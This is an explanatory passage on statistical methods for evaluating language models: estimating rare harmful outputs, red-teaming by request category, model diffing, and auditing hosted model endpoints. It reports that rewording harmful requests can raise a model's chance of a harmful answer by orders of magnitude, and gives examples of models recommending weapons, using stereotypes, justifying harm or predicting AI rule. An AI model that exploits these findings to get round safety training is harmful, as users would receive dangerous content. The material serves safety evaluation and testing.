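For graded scores, an evaluator can look at a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile of toxicity. A quantile shows where the worst 1% of answers begins but not how bad those answers are. Suppose the worst 1% of the baseline's answers all score 0.6, while in the new version half of them score 0.6 and half score 0.95. The 99th percentile is 0.6 for both.

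The mean of the worst share, which financial analysts call expected shortfall, does register the change. For the worst 1%, it rises from 0.6 to 0.775. The choice of share matters, as the example of harmful answers shows when they score 1 and all others score 0:

| | Baseline version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all answers | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 99th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
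| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 |

Neither measure adds information about answers that nobody sampled. The worst 0.1% of 10,000 answers is only ten answers, and a few scoring errors among them could change the result. Trying many shares and reporting the most alarming result also creates the multiple-testing problem described earlier.

### Rare answers to the same prompt

A harmful answer can be rare because few people send the prompt that causes it, or because a common prompt causes it only occasionally. Testing each prompt once can easily miss the second kind. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five open models 313 harmful requests, without any wording designed to get round the models' safety training. They collected one answer with the most probable token chosen at each step, and then 10,000 random answers at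 a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge that labelled the answers was a language model and could make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, a request whose 10,000 answers were all safe would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

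Wording also has a large effect on the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. Testing one wording is therefore a poor way to predict how a model will respond to the same request from many users.

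### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets larger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They measured the probability p that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and converted it into a score:

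ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls along a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1.8%. Extending the line gives:

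| One prompt in | Has a probability of at least | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.03% | −2.08 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1.8% | −1.39 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 13.5% | −0.69 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 37% | 0 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the score by 0.69. A test of 1,000 prompts might produce no failures, yet its results could still be used to predict that a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include one that fails more than a third of the time.

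Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, they were off by a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

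Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling full answers. A smaller test did sample answers, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the model would fail on the worst prompt more than half the time.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and their forecasts depended on which prompts happened to be in the test. The closest they came to comparing two versions of a model was using forecasts to choose which of two models would write the more effective attack prompts. The choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the true probabilities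 differed more than a hundredfold, it was right 79% of the time. An evaluator should therefore not expect such forecasts to reveal a doubling or tripling of risk after an update.

### Sampling suspect prompts and reweighting

An evaluator who knows roughly where failures happen can test those prompts more heavily and then correct for having done so. Suppose that 1% of a service's traffic concerns medication and that 1 in 100 answers to it is harmful. The evaluator collects 5,000 answers to medication prompts and finds 50 harmful ones, then collects 5,000 answers to other prompts and finds none. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

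0.01 × 50/5,000 + 0.99 × 0/5,000 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Without the weights, the rate would be 50/10,000, which is fifty times too high. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain only one harmful answer on average, so the targeted sample measures the medication risk far more precisely.

This kind of sampling does much less for the other 99% of traffic. Finding no harmful answers in 5,000 is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.06%, six times the estimated total. The correction also requires accurate figures for each group's share of traffic, and these shares change. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for failures too rare to appear in their simulation, but caution that it could miss failures caused by new abilities or tools that old conversations never involved.

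The same idea works for rare answers to a single prompt. This technique, importance sampling, draws answers from an altered model q that misbehaves more often than the target model p, and gives each answer x a weight:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Here k is the number of answers and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.2. Each occurrence then counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 answers from the altered model will be that one, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001, which matches the target's probability.

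The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the target can. If it produces some of them very rarely, most samples will miss them and give too low an estimate, while an occasional sample will include one with a very large weight. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But they compared it with ordinary samples of 10,000 answers, which contain only about one harmful answer at that rate, so the evidence is stronger for more common failures. The method also requires the target's model weights, so an outside evaluator cannot use it on a closed commercial model.

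### Reaching the tail in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) published in September, estimates rare probabilities without access to the weights. It studies two failures that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that almost entirely repeat themselves. The method, RareTrap, works as follows for length:

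1. **Generate prompts.** It draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the token embeddings of a small "surrogate" model. It does this 1,000 times.
2. **Keep the worst tenth.** It sends the prompts to the target model and keeps the 100 that produced the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets a threshold.
3. **Vary them.** It makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts and accepts only changes whose answers stay above the threshold. The rules for accepting changes preserve the original distribution of prompts above that threshold. This brings the group back to 1,000.
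4. **Repeat.** It continues until at least a tenth of the group reaches 20,000 tokens.
5. **Multiply.** The estimate is 0.1 for each completed step, times the share of the last group that reached the target.

For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the thresholds were 637 and then 1,267 tokens, and 93% of the last group reached 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%. The table gives the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of answer length in each group, with answers cut off at 20,003 tokens:

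| Group | Nemotron Nano 9B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample | 309 / 386 / 510 | 48 / 66 / 132 |
| Starting group | 304 / 375 / 502 | 49 / 69 / 159 |
| After one step | 678 / 739 / 886 | 553 / 651 / 784 |
| After two steps | 20,003 / 20,003 / 20,003 | 1,077 / 4,159 / 19,739 |

Answers of 20,000 tokens could not be predicted from the ordinary quartiles. However, RareTrap used 2,800 prompts for Nemotron, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about 26 such answers. RareTrap's steps save more prompts when failures are rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimated failure rate was 0.03%, so 3,700 random prompts would have produced only about one failure. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against direct sampling and found good agreement, but they do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

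They tested ten open-weight models on both failures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on length. GPT-5.4 exceeded 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude did so on 0.03%. These rates can't be compared fairly because the reasoning settings differed and a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude.

The results depend heavily on the prompt distribution. The table shows the estimated probability of at least 20,000 tokens when the prompts came from the tested model's own embeddings and from those of the small model Qwen3-0.6B:

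| Tested model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Even with the same surrogate, using a different rule to turn the random numbers into prompts can change the tail. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a median answer length of 950 tokens with RareTrap's rule and 927 with a simpler one. But the 75th percentile was at the cut-off with RareTrap's rule and 1,222 tokens with the simpler one.

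The prompts are also mostly unreadable strings of characters from several scripts, which few users would send. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the failures happen in deployment. An evaluator could still use the method to compare two versions if the surrogate, the conversion rule and the prompt length stay the same.

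### Searching for categories of ordinary requests

Automated searches for failures often produce prompts so specific that no real user would type them. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for categories of ordinary requests that lead to failures. One language model proposes a category, such as requests in Chinese about family roles, and another writes varied requests that fit it. The target model answers them, and a scorer rates how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A filter gives low scores to requests that openly ask for bad behaviour. The category's score is the average over its requests.

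Two methods search for high-scoring categories. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other keeps a pool of the worst requests found so far, uses a language model to identify what they have in common, and tests related categories to find which features matter. Both found higher-scoring categories than random sampling, and the second usually improved faster when the budget was small.

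The researchers tested seven models against 12 principles. When users asked GPT-4.1 Mini for a list of prison survival items, it recommended illegal weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 used sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked for a long-range timeline of technology. Rahn and colleagues report that this was much more likely if the request was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

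Such a search finds failures but does not estimate how often they happen. The number of violations in a category depends on both its violation rate and its share of traffic. Suppose one category produces violations 40% of the time but accounts for one request in a million, while another produces them 0.1% of the time but accounts for 5% of requests. In a million requests, the first would cause 0.4 violations on average and the second 50, yet the search would rank the first far higher. The search's score also measures average severity rather than violation rate.

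To estimate how often violations occur, the evaluator would need to label a sample of real traffic to find the category's share, then measure the violation rate on real requests from that category. The rate should come from new answers, as with any prompts picked for their results. The result still covers only the categories the search found. Jones and colleagues note that a search can miss failures altogether if it covers the wrong area or stops too early.

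If an evaluator comparing two versions of a model searches only the new one for bad categories and then tests both on them, the new version will tend to look worse even if the two are equally safe overall, because the evaluator looked only for its weaknesses. It is fairer to search both versions with the same budget, combine the categories, and test both versions on new requests from all of them.

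## Finding out what changed

A distance between two versions of a model doesn't show which answers changed. A total variation distance of 0.20 could come from more refusals, longer answers or a new tendency to use tables. To investigate, an evaluator can look at the cells whose shares changed most, read the two versions' answers side by side, or have a language model describe the differences. Each approach produces guesses, which the evaluator then has to check on new answers.

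### Ranking cells by their contribution

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a sum over cells, so an evaluator can calculate how much each cell adds to it. If a cell holds a share p of the baseline's answers and q of the new version's, and m is the average of the two, the cell contributes

½ [p ln(p/m) + q ln(q/m)]

This is never negative, unlike the separate terms of KL divergence, which makes it convenient for ranking. In the four-kinds example, the contributions are:

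| Kind of answer | Baseline | New version | Part of total variation distance | Part of Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0262 nats (63%) |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0131 nats (32%) |
| Direct answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0023 nats (5%) |
| Clarifying question | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Refusals and direct answers both rose by ten percentage points, so they contribute equally to the total variation distance. Refusals contribute nearly six times as much to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because they tripled while direct answers rose by only a fifth.

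Chance also adds an average of about 1/(4n) nats to every cell when there are n answers from each version. An evaluator who tests many cells individually needs one of the corrections for multiple tests described earlier.

### From a cell to a tested statement

Suppose two versions of an assistant each answer 2,000 prompts once, and the evaluator sorts the answers into 20 cells. One cell grows from 40 answers in the first version to 120 in the second. It contributes 0.0052 nats to the divergence between the versions, about 40 times what a cell would contribute on average by chance. The evaluator reads 20 of the cell's answers, picked at random, and notices that most concern health and most tell the user to consult a professional, either of which could explain the growth.

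To find out, the evaluator collects answers from both versions to 500 new prompts. A judge sees each pair in random order, without knowing which version wrote which answer, and decides which one fits a given statement better, if either does. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, summarise such judgments with two numbers. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one of the answers, and accuracy is the share of those picks that match the predicted version. The results might be:

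| Statement about the new version | Picks new version | Picks baseline | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It talks about health more | 31 | 29 | 440 | 12% | 52% | 0.45 |
| It more often tells users to consult a professional | 45 | 15 | 440 | 12% | 75% | 0.00007 |

The p-value is the probability of getting at least that many correct picks by tossing a fair coin 60 times. The statement about health described the cell accurately but not the change, because both versions answered the same prompts and so talked about health equally often. The results support the statement about professionals.

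Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately because a combined score can hide a large difference between them. One common score is frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which is 0.06 for the statement about professionals. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right version would score 0.10, and so would one that appears in every pair but identifies the right version only 55% of the time.

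### Reading two sets of answers side by side

Reading answers is slow, and readers may not agree on what counts as a difference. The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed often sampled five to ten answers to get a feel for a prompt, and found long lists overwhelming. One researcher had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and she wondered whether that made the stories similar.

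Reif and colleagues built a visual tool, GROVE, that merges many answers into one graph. Each answer is a path that runs from left to right through its words, and the paths meet where answers use the same or similar words. Words that appear in more answers are larger. The researchers then compared the graph with a plain list in three experiments, in which crowdworkers played the role of game designers working on prompts for a fantasy game:

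| Task | Participants analysed | Accuracy with the graph compared with the list | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets of answers is more varied | 36 | 12 points higher | 0.012 |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 answers | 26 | 5.7 points lower | 0.009 |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 answers | 40 | 10 points lower | 0.002 |

Of these tasks, finding specific differences is the closest to comparing two versions of a model, and the plain list worked better for it than the graph. But participants in all three experiments thought the graph gave them a better understanding of the range of answers, so people's preference for a display is a poor guide to how well they will spot changes with it.

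The two sets came from different prompts or temperatures, not from different models. The result on variety is less certain than its p-value suggests, because Reif and colleagues counted the set with the higher temperature as the more varied one. The temperatures differed by only 0.1, so in some samples the lower-temperature set could easily have been more varied by chance. The graph works best for short answers with a similar structure and becomes unreadable when answers are long and diverge early.

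### Having a language model propose differences

A language model can read far more answers than a person can, but it may describe differences that aren't there. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, address this by testing every description on answers that played no part in forming it. They compare an original model with an altered one as follows:

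1. Group the prompts into contexts, which are sets of prompts on similar subjects.
2. Collect answers to the same prompts from both models, with the same sampling settings.
3. Split the prompts in each context into two parts, one for forming a hypothesis and one for testing it. All answers to a prompt stay in the same part.
4. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the first part and ask for a description of how the models differ, in at most 100 words. The researchers used GPT-5 for this.
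5. Show a second language model the description and one answer from the second part, along with its prompt but not the name of the model that wrote it. The judge rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the description of the original model. The researchers used a Qwen3 model and collected 120 to 400 ratings per description in their main experiments.
6. Calculate the AUC, which is the probability that an answer from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the altered model. It is 0.5 if the description is useless and 1 if it separates the models perfectly.
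7. Test whether each AUC is above 0.5 with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the ratings. Then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% to each collection of prompts.

GPT-5 finally summarises the validated descriptions as a list of themes, which nobody tests statistically. The whole process costs about 9 cents per description.

Pope and colleagues first tried the method on differences they had planted. They told one copy of a Gemini model to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism, and compared it with an unmodified copy on prompts about 35 other traits. For each of the 36 traits, every run produced at least one validated description that named the planted trait.

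### Side effects of three interventions

They then applied the method to three real changes. One was a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). Another was a Llama 3 8B model with ten facts altered directly in its weights (knowledge editing). The last was a Llama 2 7B model trained to forget Harry Potter (unlearning). The table shows the average number of validated descriptions over three runs, with the number tested in the column headings:

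| Intervention | Persona: traits and opinions (135) | BOLD: unfinished Wikipedia sentences (50) | TruthfulQA: common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

Distillation had some predictable effects, such as more step-by-step reasoning. The distilled model also rejected harmful and deceptive suggestions more consistently than the original. Pope and colleagues think this may come from DeepSeek's training with human feedback.

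Knowledge editing had stranger effects. The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described film actors as exiles or political prisoners. One of the ten edits had changed the place of a man's death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model also turned ordinary questions into psychological tests and was somewhat more willing to justify harm. A standard evaluation of the same traits, based on the probability of answering "yes" or "no", showed little sign of these changes, with scores moving by only about 0.015 on average.

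After unlearning, the model more often left sentences unfinished or completed them with vague or false information. None of the descriptions from BOLD mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was small (AUC of at most 0.644) and appeared almost only on BOLD, so an evaluator using only the Persona prompts would have found nothing.

The method produced no validated descriptions for unlearning on Persona, which is evidence that it does not readily invent differences. But it could still have missed small ones. If only one of 135 descriptions captures a real difference, it needs an AUC of around 0.60 to be significant, even with 400 ratings per description.

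### What a validated description establishes

A validated description helps a judge tell two models apart, but parts of it can still be wrong. In the experiment with planted traits, nearly 99% of contexts produced a validated description, but only 65% produced one that named the planted trait. The other descriptions mostly mentioned related but vaguer traits, and they still had an average AUC of 0.90.

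Descriptions also tend to combine several differences, because each extra clue helps the judge. Pope and colleagues shortened one description of how distillation changed answers about narcissism, and its AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.746. An evaluator who wants to rely on one claim in a description should therefore test that claim separately.

The results on TruthfulQA may be less certain than the others. Its 817 questions work out to about 54 per context, and only some of those were available for testing. Each description received 120 to 400 ratings, so many must have been for answers to the same question. The Mann-Whitney test treats these ratings as independent, which can make p-values too small.

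### Comparing features with a sparse autoencoder

Another approach looks for differences in the concepts that a language model represents internally when it reads the answers. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, x, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features", chosen from many thousands, and then reconstructs the original list, x̂, from them. Training minimises

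‖x − x̂‖² + λ × total strength of the active features

The penalty, whose size depends on λ, keeps most features at zero. Those that remain active often correspond to something recognisable, such as table syntax.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a way to compare two models with such features. In the version that Kempf and colleagues used, the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the answers from both. The evaluator counts how many of each model's answers activate each feature, picks the features whose counts differ most, and has a language model describe them. This resembles ranking cells by the change in their shares, except that an answer belongs to only one cell but can activate many features.

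Kempf and colleagues compared this with a method based only on language models. For each of 1,000 prompts from real conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between two answers. An algorithm clusters the differences, and Gemini summarises each cluster as one statement. The method discards a cluster if less than 65% of its differences point to the same model. Both methods' statements then go through the test described earlier, on 500 new prompts.

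### A planted fault that both methods found and one that both missed

In one experiment, the altered model was a Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, which makes a model give harmful advice more generally. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The language-model method's statement, that the altered model gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice, had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of 500 pairs. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%. The autoencoder's closest statement, about harmful advice in the form of overly simple solutions, had an accuracy of 96.5% and a frequency of 17.2%. Only the language-model method detected that the altered model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

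Another experiment used a Gemma 2 9B model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods detected shorter and more repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the training, but neither detected the assumption about gender. The model did show this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why and found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal the assumption. They collected 200 answers to each of these prompts from both the original and the altered model. Both models assumed the user was female less than 7% of the time, and the difference between them was not significant. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts found no difference either. Collecting more answers to ordinary prompts therefore probably wouldn't have helped, but using prompts written to bring out the assumption might have.

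Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the altered model's internal activations could also have revealed the change. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability series, describes one tool for this, the crosscoder, which is a single sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the idea to models with different architectures, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents it as a way to find behavioural differences in new models. An outside evaluator can't use it on a closed commercial model because it requires the model's activations.

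### When style crowds out substance

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of a commercial model, the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. Many of the differences that both methods found were in formatting, with the preview using more headings, tables and mathematical notation. The researchers confirmed part of this by counting. The share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing formulas from 5.2% to 11.1%. But when three language models rated how interesting the statements were, they gave those about tables and headings the lowest possible score.

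This comparison was also harder than the ones with planted faults. Statements from the language-model method were 63% accurate on average, and those from the autoencoder were 72% accurate, compared with more than 87% for both methods in the other experiments. Ordinary updates may often be like this, with some obvious changes in style and others that are hard to describe reliably.

Looking more closely at the words does not solve the problem. Kempf and colleagues searched the Gemini answers for the tokens on which the two versions disagreed most and had both versions continue from those points. The continuations differed mainly in heading styles, formula symbols and minor wording.

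Pope and colleagues instead tell the describing model to concentrate on content more than style. Their system also periodically lists the themes it has already covered and asks for different ones. When they switched this step off for distillation, the average AUC rose from 0.702 to 0.755, but the descriptions overlapped more because the model kept returning to the easiest differences. An evaluator can also strip headings, tables and bold type from all the answers and run the comparison again. The original comparison is worth keeping too, because users may care about a change in formatting.

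### Biases of the describing model

The results also depend on which language models propose and test the differences. Knowledge editing produced an average of 29.3 validated descriptions per collection of prompts with Qwen3 as the judge, 16.7 with GPT-5 nano and 14.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With all three judges, distillation appeared to change behaviour the most and unlearning the least, so the broad conclusions are more reliable than the individual descriptions.

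A single judge can even be inconsistent. Kempf and colleagues found two travel articles that advised modest clothing "especially for women", but Gemini 2.5 Flash classified only one as assuming a female reader. They used this model both to write the statements and to test them, so the same misunderstanding could affect both steps. Pope and colleagues reduce this risk by using models from different companies, but two models can still miss the same things.

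An evaluator can look for blind spots by planting a known difference in the answers. *What's the Difference?* (2025), which presents a tool that compares sets of texts by their word patterns, does this with stories about doctors. Men make up half of the doctors in one set and between 60% and 90% in the other. If a describing model misses even the shift to 90%, the lack of a similar bias in its report on a new version is very little evidence that the bias is absent.

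## Whether these methods catch changes that averages miss

Planting a known difference between two versions of a model is the fairest way to find out whether comparing whole distributions is worth the extra effort, though an independently confirmed difference can also work. The evaluator runs one test on the average score and another on the distributions, using the same answers and the same false-positive rate for both. If the distribution test had more answers or better prompts, these could explain its success. The demonstration is convincing if only the distribution test detects the difference and the average is one that a competent evaluator would have chosen.

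Few studies ran both tests. The table sorts the main comparisons in this field by how close they come:

| Comparison | Was the shift known to be real? | Did the average move on the same answers? | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef compressed to 4 bits (Blagojevich and Sunderland) | Yes | By 0.02 points | Met |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B across wordings (Faghih and colleagues) | Yes | By at most 0.1 points | Met, if the other gaps exceed chance |
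| Llama 3 8B with edited facts (Pope and colleagues) | Yes | By about 0.015, but on yes-or-no questions instead of free text | Close |
| Hosted Llama models on programming problems (Gao and colleagues) | Only for some pairs | Very little in several pairs | Close |
| Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on unrelated tasks (Richter and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, along with the distribution | Not met |
| Planted changes to models (Gao and colleagues, Leshin and colleagues) | Yes | Nobody checked | Not tested |

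The compressed Clef model is the clearest example of a change that average accuracy misses. Compression changed more than six times as many decisions as switching engines did, but about as many answers became right as became wrong, so a McNemar test finds no significant change in accuracy (statistic 0.04). Most decisions that compression changes are close calls, so this shift may not have mattered much to users. The difference between the two Llama models is more consequential, because the newer one was right in all five wordings of a question 10 points less often.

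Both cases rely on item-by-item results. Nobody has yet met the standard with clusters or embedding distances on free text, although Pope and colleagues came close.

### Checking a hosted model against its published weights

Companies that host open models can compress or alter them without telling customers. Gao and colleagues call detecting such changes Model Equality Testing. The auditor uses a two-sample test to compare the service's answers with answers from a reference, such as the weights Meta publishes. Auditors more often check accuracy on short questions, with the model choosing its most probable token at each step. Gao and colleagues object that this tests only the most likely next token, whereas customers usually receive sampled answers.

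Their test uses maximum mean discrepancy, which is closely related to a comparison of averages:

MMD² = ‖average φ(x) − average φ(y)‖²

Here φ turns an answer into a list of numbers called features. If φ has a single entry, which is 1 when a program passes its tests and 0 when it fails, MMD² is the squared difference in accuracy. If φ has a separate entry for every possible text, the test can detect any difference with enough samples, but small samples of long answers may contain no two identical texts. The token-matching kernel that Gao and colleagues chose falls between these extremes, and the test using it needed fewer samples than the other four they tried.

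In their simulations, models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. Each version gave about 250 answers of at most 50 tokens. The table shows how often the test detected each change at a significance level of 5%:

| Change | Power |
|---|---|
| Compression or watermarking (median) | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 8B replaced by Llama 3.1 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B replaced by Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
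| Replacement by a model from another family | 100% |

The replacement tests were harder because they compared characters instead of tokens, so the rows don't rank the changes fairly. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. The test worked even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so prompts unrelated to the training data can sometimes reveal a change.

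The same two models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, differed by at most 0.1 points in average success on MMLU. A few hundred short continuations can therefore usually distinguish two versions that the average score on a large benchmark could not. But the two studies used different prompts and settings, so they don't compare the methods on the same answers.

#### Distance and accuracy on programming problems

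Gao and colleagues came closest to showing that these methods catch changes that averages miss. They plotted the distance between pairs of models against the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Pairs with a larger difference in accuracy tended to be further apart, but that difference explained only 39% of the variation in distance. Several pairs were far apart despite having nearly the same accuracy.

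These were often pairs in which both models solved fewer than 10% of the problems. In one pair, Perplexity's version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code, while a 4-bit copy produced nonsense, such as a word followed by a row of exclamation marks. The distributional measure detected a difference that accuracy missed. However, a developer would probably have rejected both models on accuracy alone, and could have told them apart by the share of answers that contained any code.

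#### What the audit of commercial services found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four Llama models, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and printed examples suggest that their answers varied less than the reference model's. When asked to continue a reference to a book, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B named the same publisher and year in all three examples, while the reference model's three answers differed.

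The companies did not confirm what they had changed, so these alarms do not count as detections of a known shift. A pass also does not prove that a service matches the reference. Together.ai had disclosed that it used compression, but all its endpoints passed. The test may have missed the compression, or the company may not have compressed these models. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its three authors, is a co-founder of Together.ai.

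### Watching one service over time

A customer of a closed model has no published weights to use as a reference. Stability Monitor, the system built by Leshin and colleagues, instead compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, using the per-prompt energy distances described earlier. When the combined evidence from successive checks passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest sample the new baseline.

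Leshin and colleagues tested this by altering a model on their own server while the monitor ran every hour:

| Planted change | Example | Checks until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B | 1 |
| Engine | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Compression | Qwen2.5 14B from 16 bits to 8 | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

Detecting the temperature change took 14,400 requests, at 800 per check. The changes of engine and compression are more informative than the replacement of Qwen with Llama, which would probably have changed accuracy as well. If every answer had been marked right or wrong and varied as much as the Sonnet agent's, a change in accuracy between two checks would have needed to be about 2 points to be statistically significant. Compressing Clef to 8 bits lowered its scores by at most 0.2 points. A test on average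 accuracy with the same number of answers might therefore have missed the compression, but Leshin and colleagues did not score the answers or run such a test.

They also monitored companies that hosted Kimi K2, an open model developed by Moonshot. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's service produced an alarm, while Moonshot's own service produced none. In December the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is good evidence that an outsider can detect a real change in a live service from its answers alone. It does not show that the answers got worse, or that an average score would have stayed the same.

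DeepInfra's alarms are harder to interpret. A company may send requests to several kinds of hardware, so each check could reach a different mix of machines, and the service would vary constantly even if nobody had updated anything. DeepInfra had passed all its tests in the 2024 audit, although those tests used different models and a different reference.

To find unusual hosts, Leshin and colleagues measure how far each host's answers are from the combined answers of all the others, and divide this by the median distance. A host with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the typical host. But no host would stand out if they all adopted the same faulty update at once.

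### Probing a model where it is undecided

An auditor who only wants to know whether something changed can use far fewer tokens. B3IT, a method Leshin and colleagues described in 2026, searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely. It samples these at a low temperature, which magnifies small changes.

Suppose that two tokens are exactly tied, so each has a probability of 50%. An update then raises the model's raw score for the first token by d = 0.1. At temperature T, that token's new probability is

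p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T))

At a temperature of 1, p is 52.5%, and an auditor would need about 6,300 one-token answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. At a temperature of 0.1, p is 73%, and about 70 from each are enough.

The auditor has to find border inputs separately for each service, and may have to find new ones after a change. Stability Monitor avoids this by using the same prompts for every model. Border inputs are also a poor guide to how much a change matters, because an update that is barely noticeable in ordinary use can greatly change how often the model picks each of the tied options.

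### Complaints about deployed models

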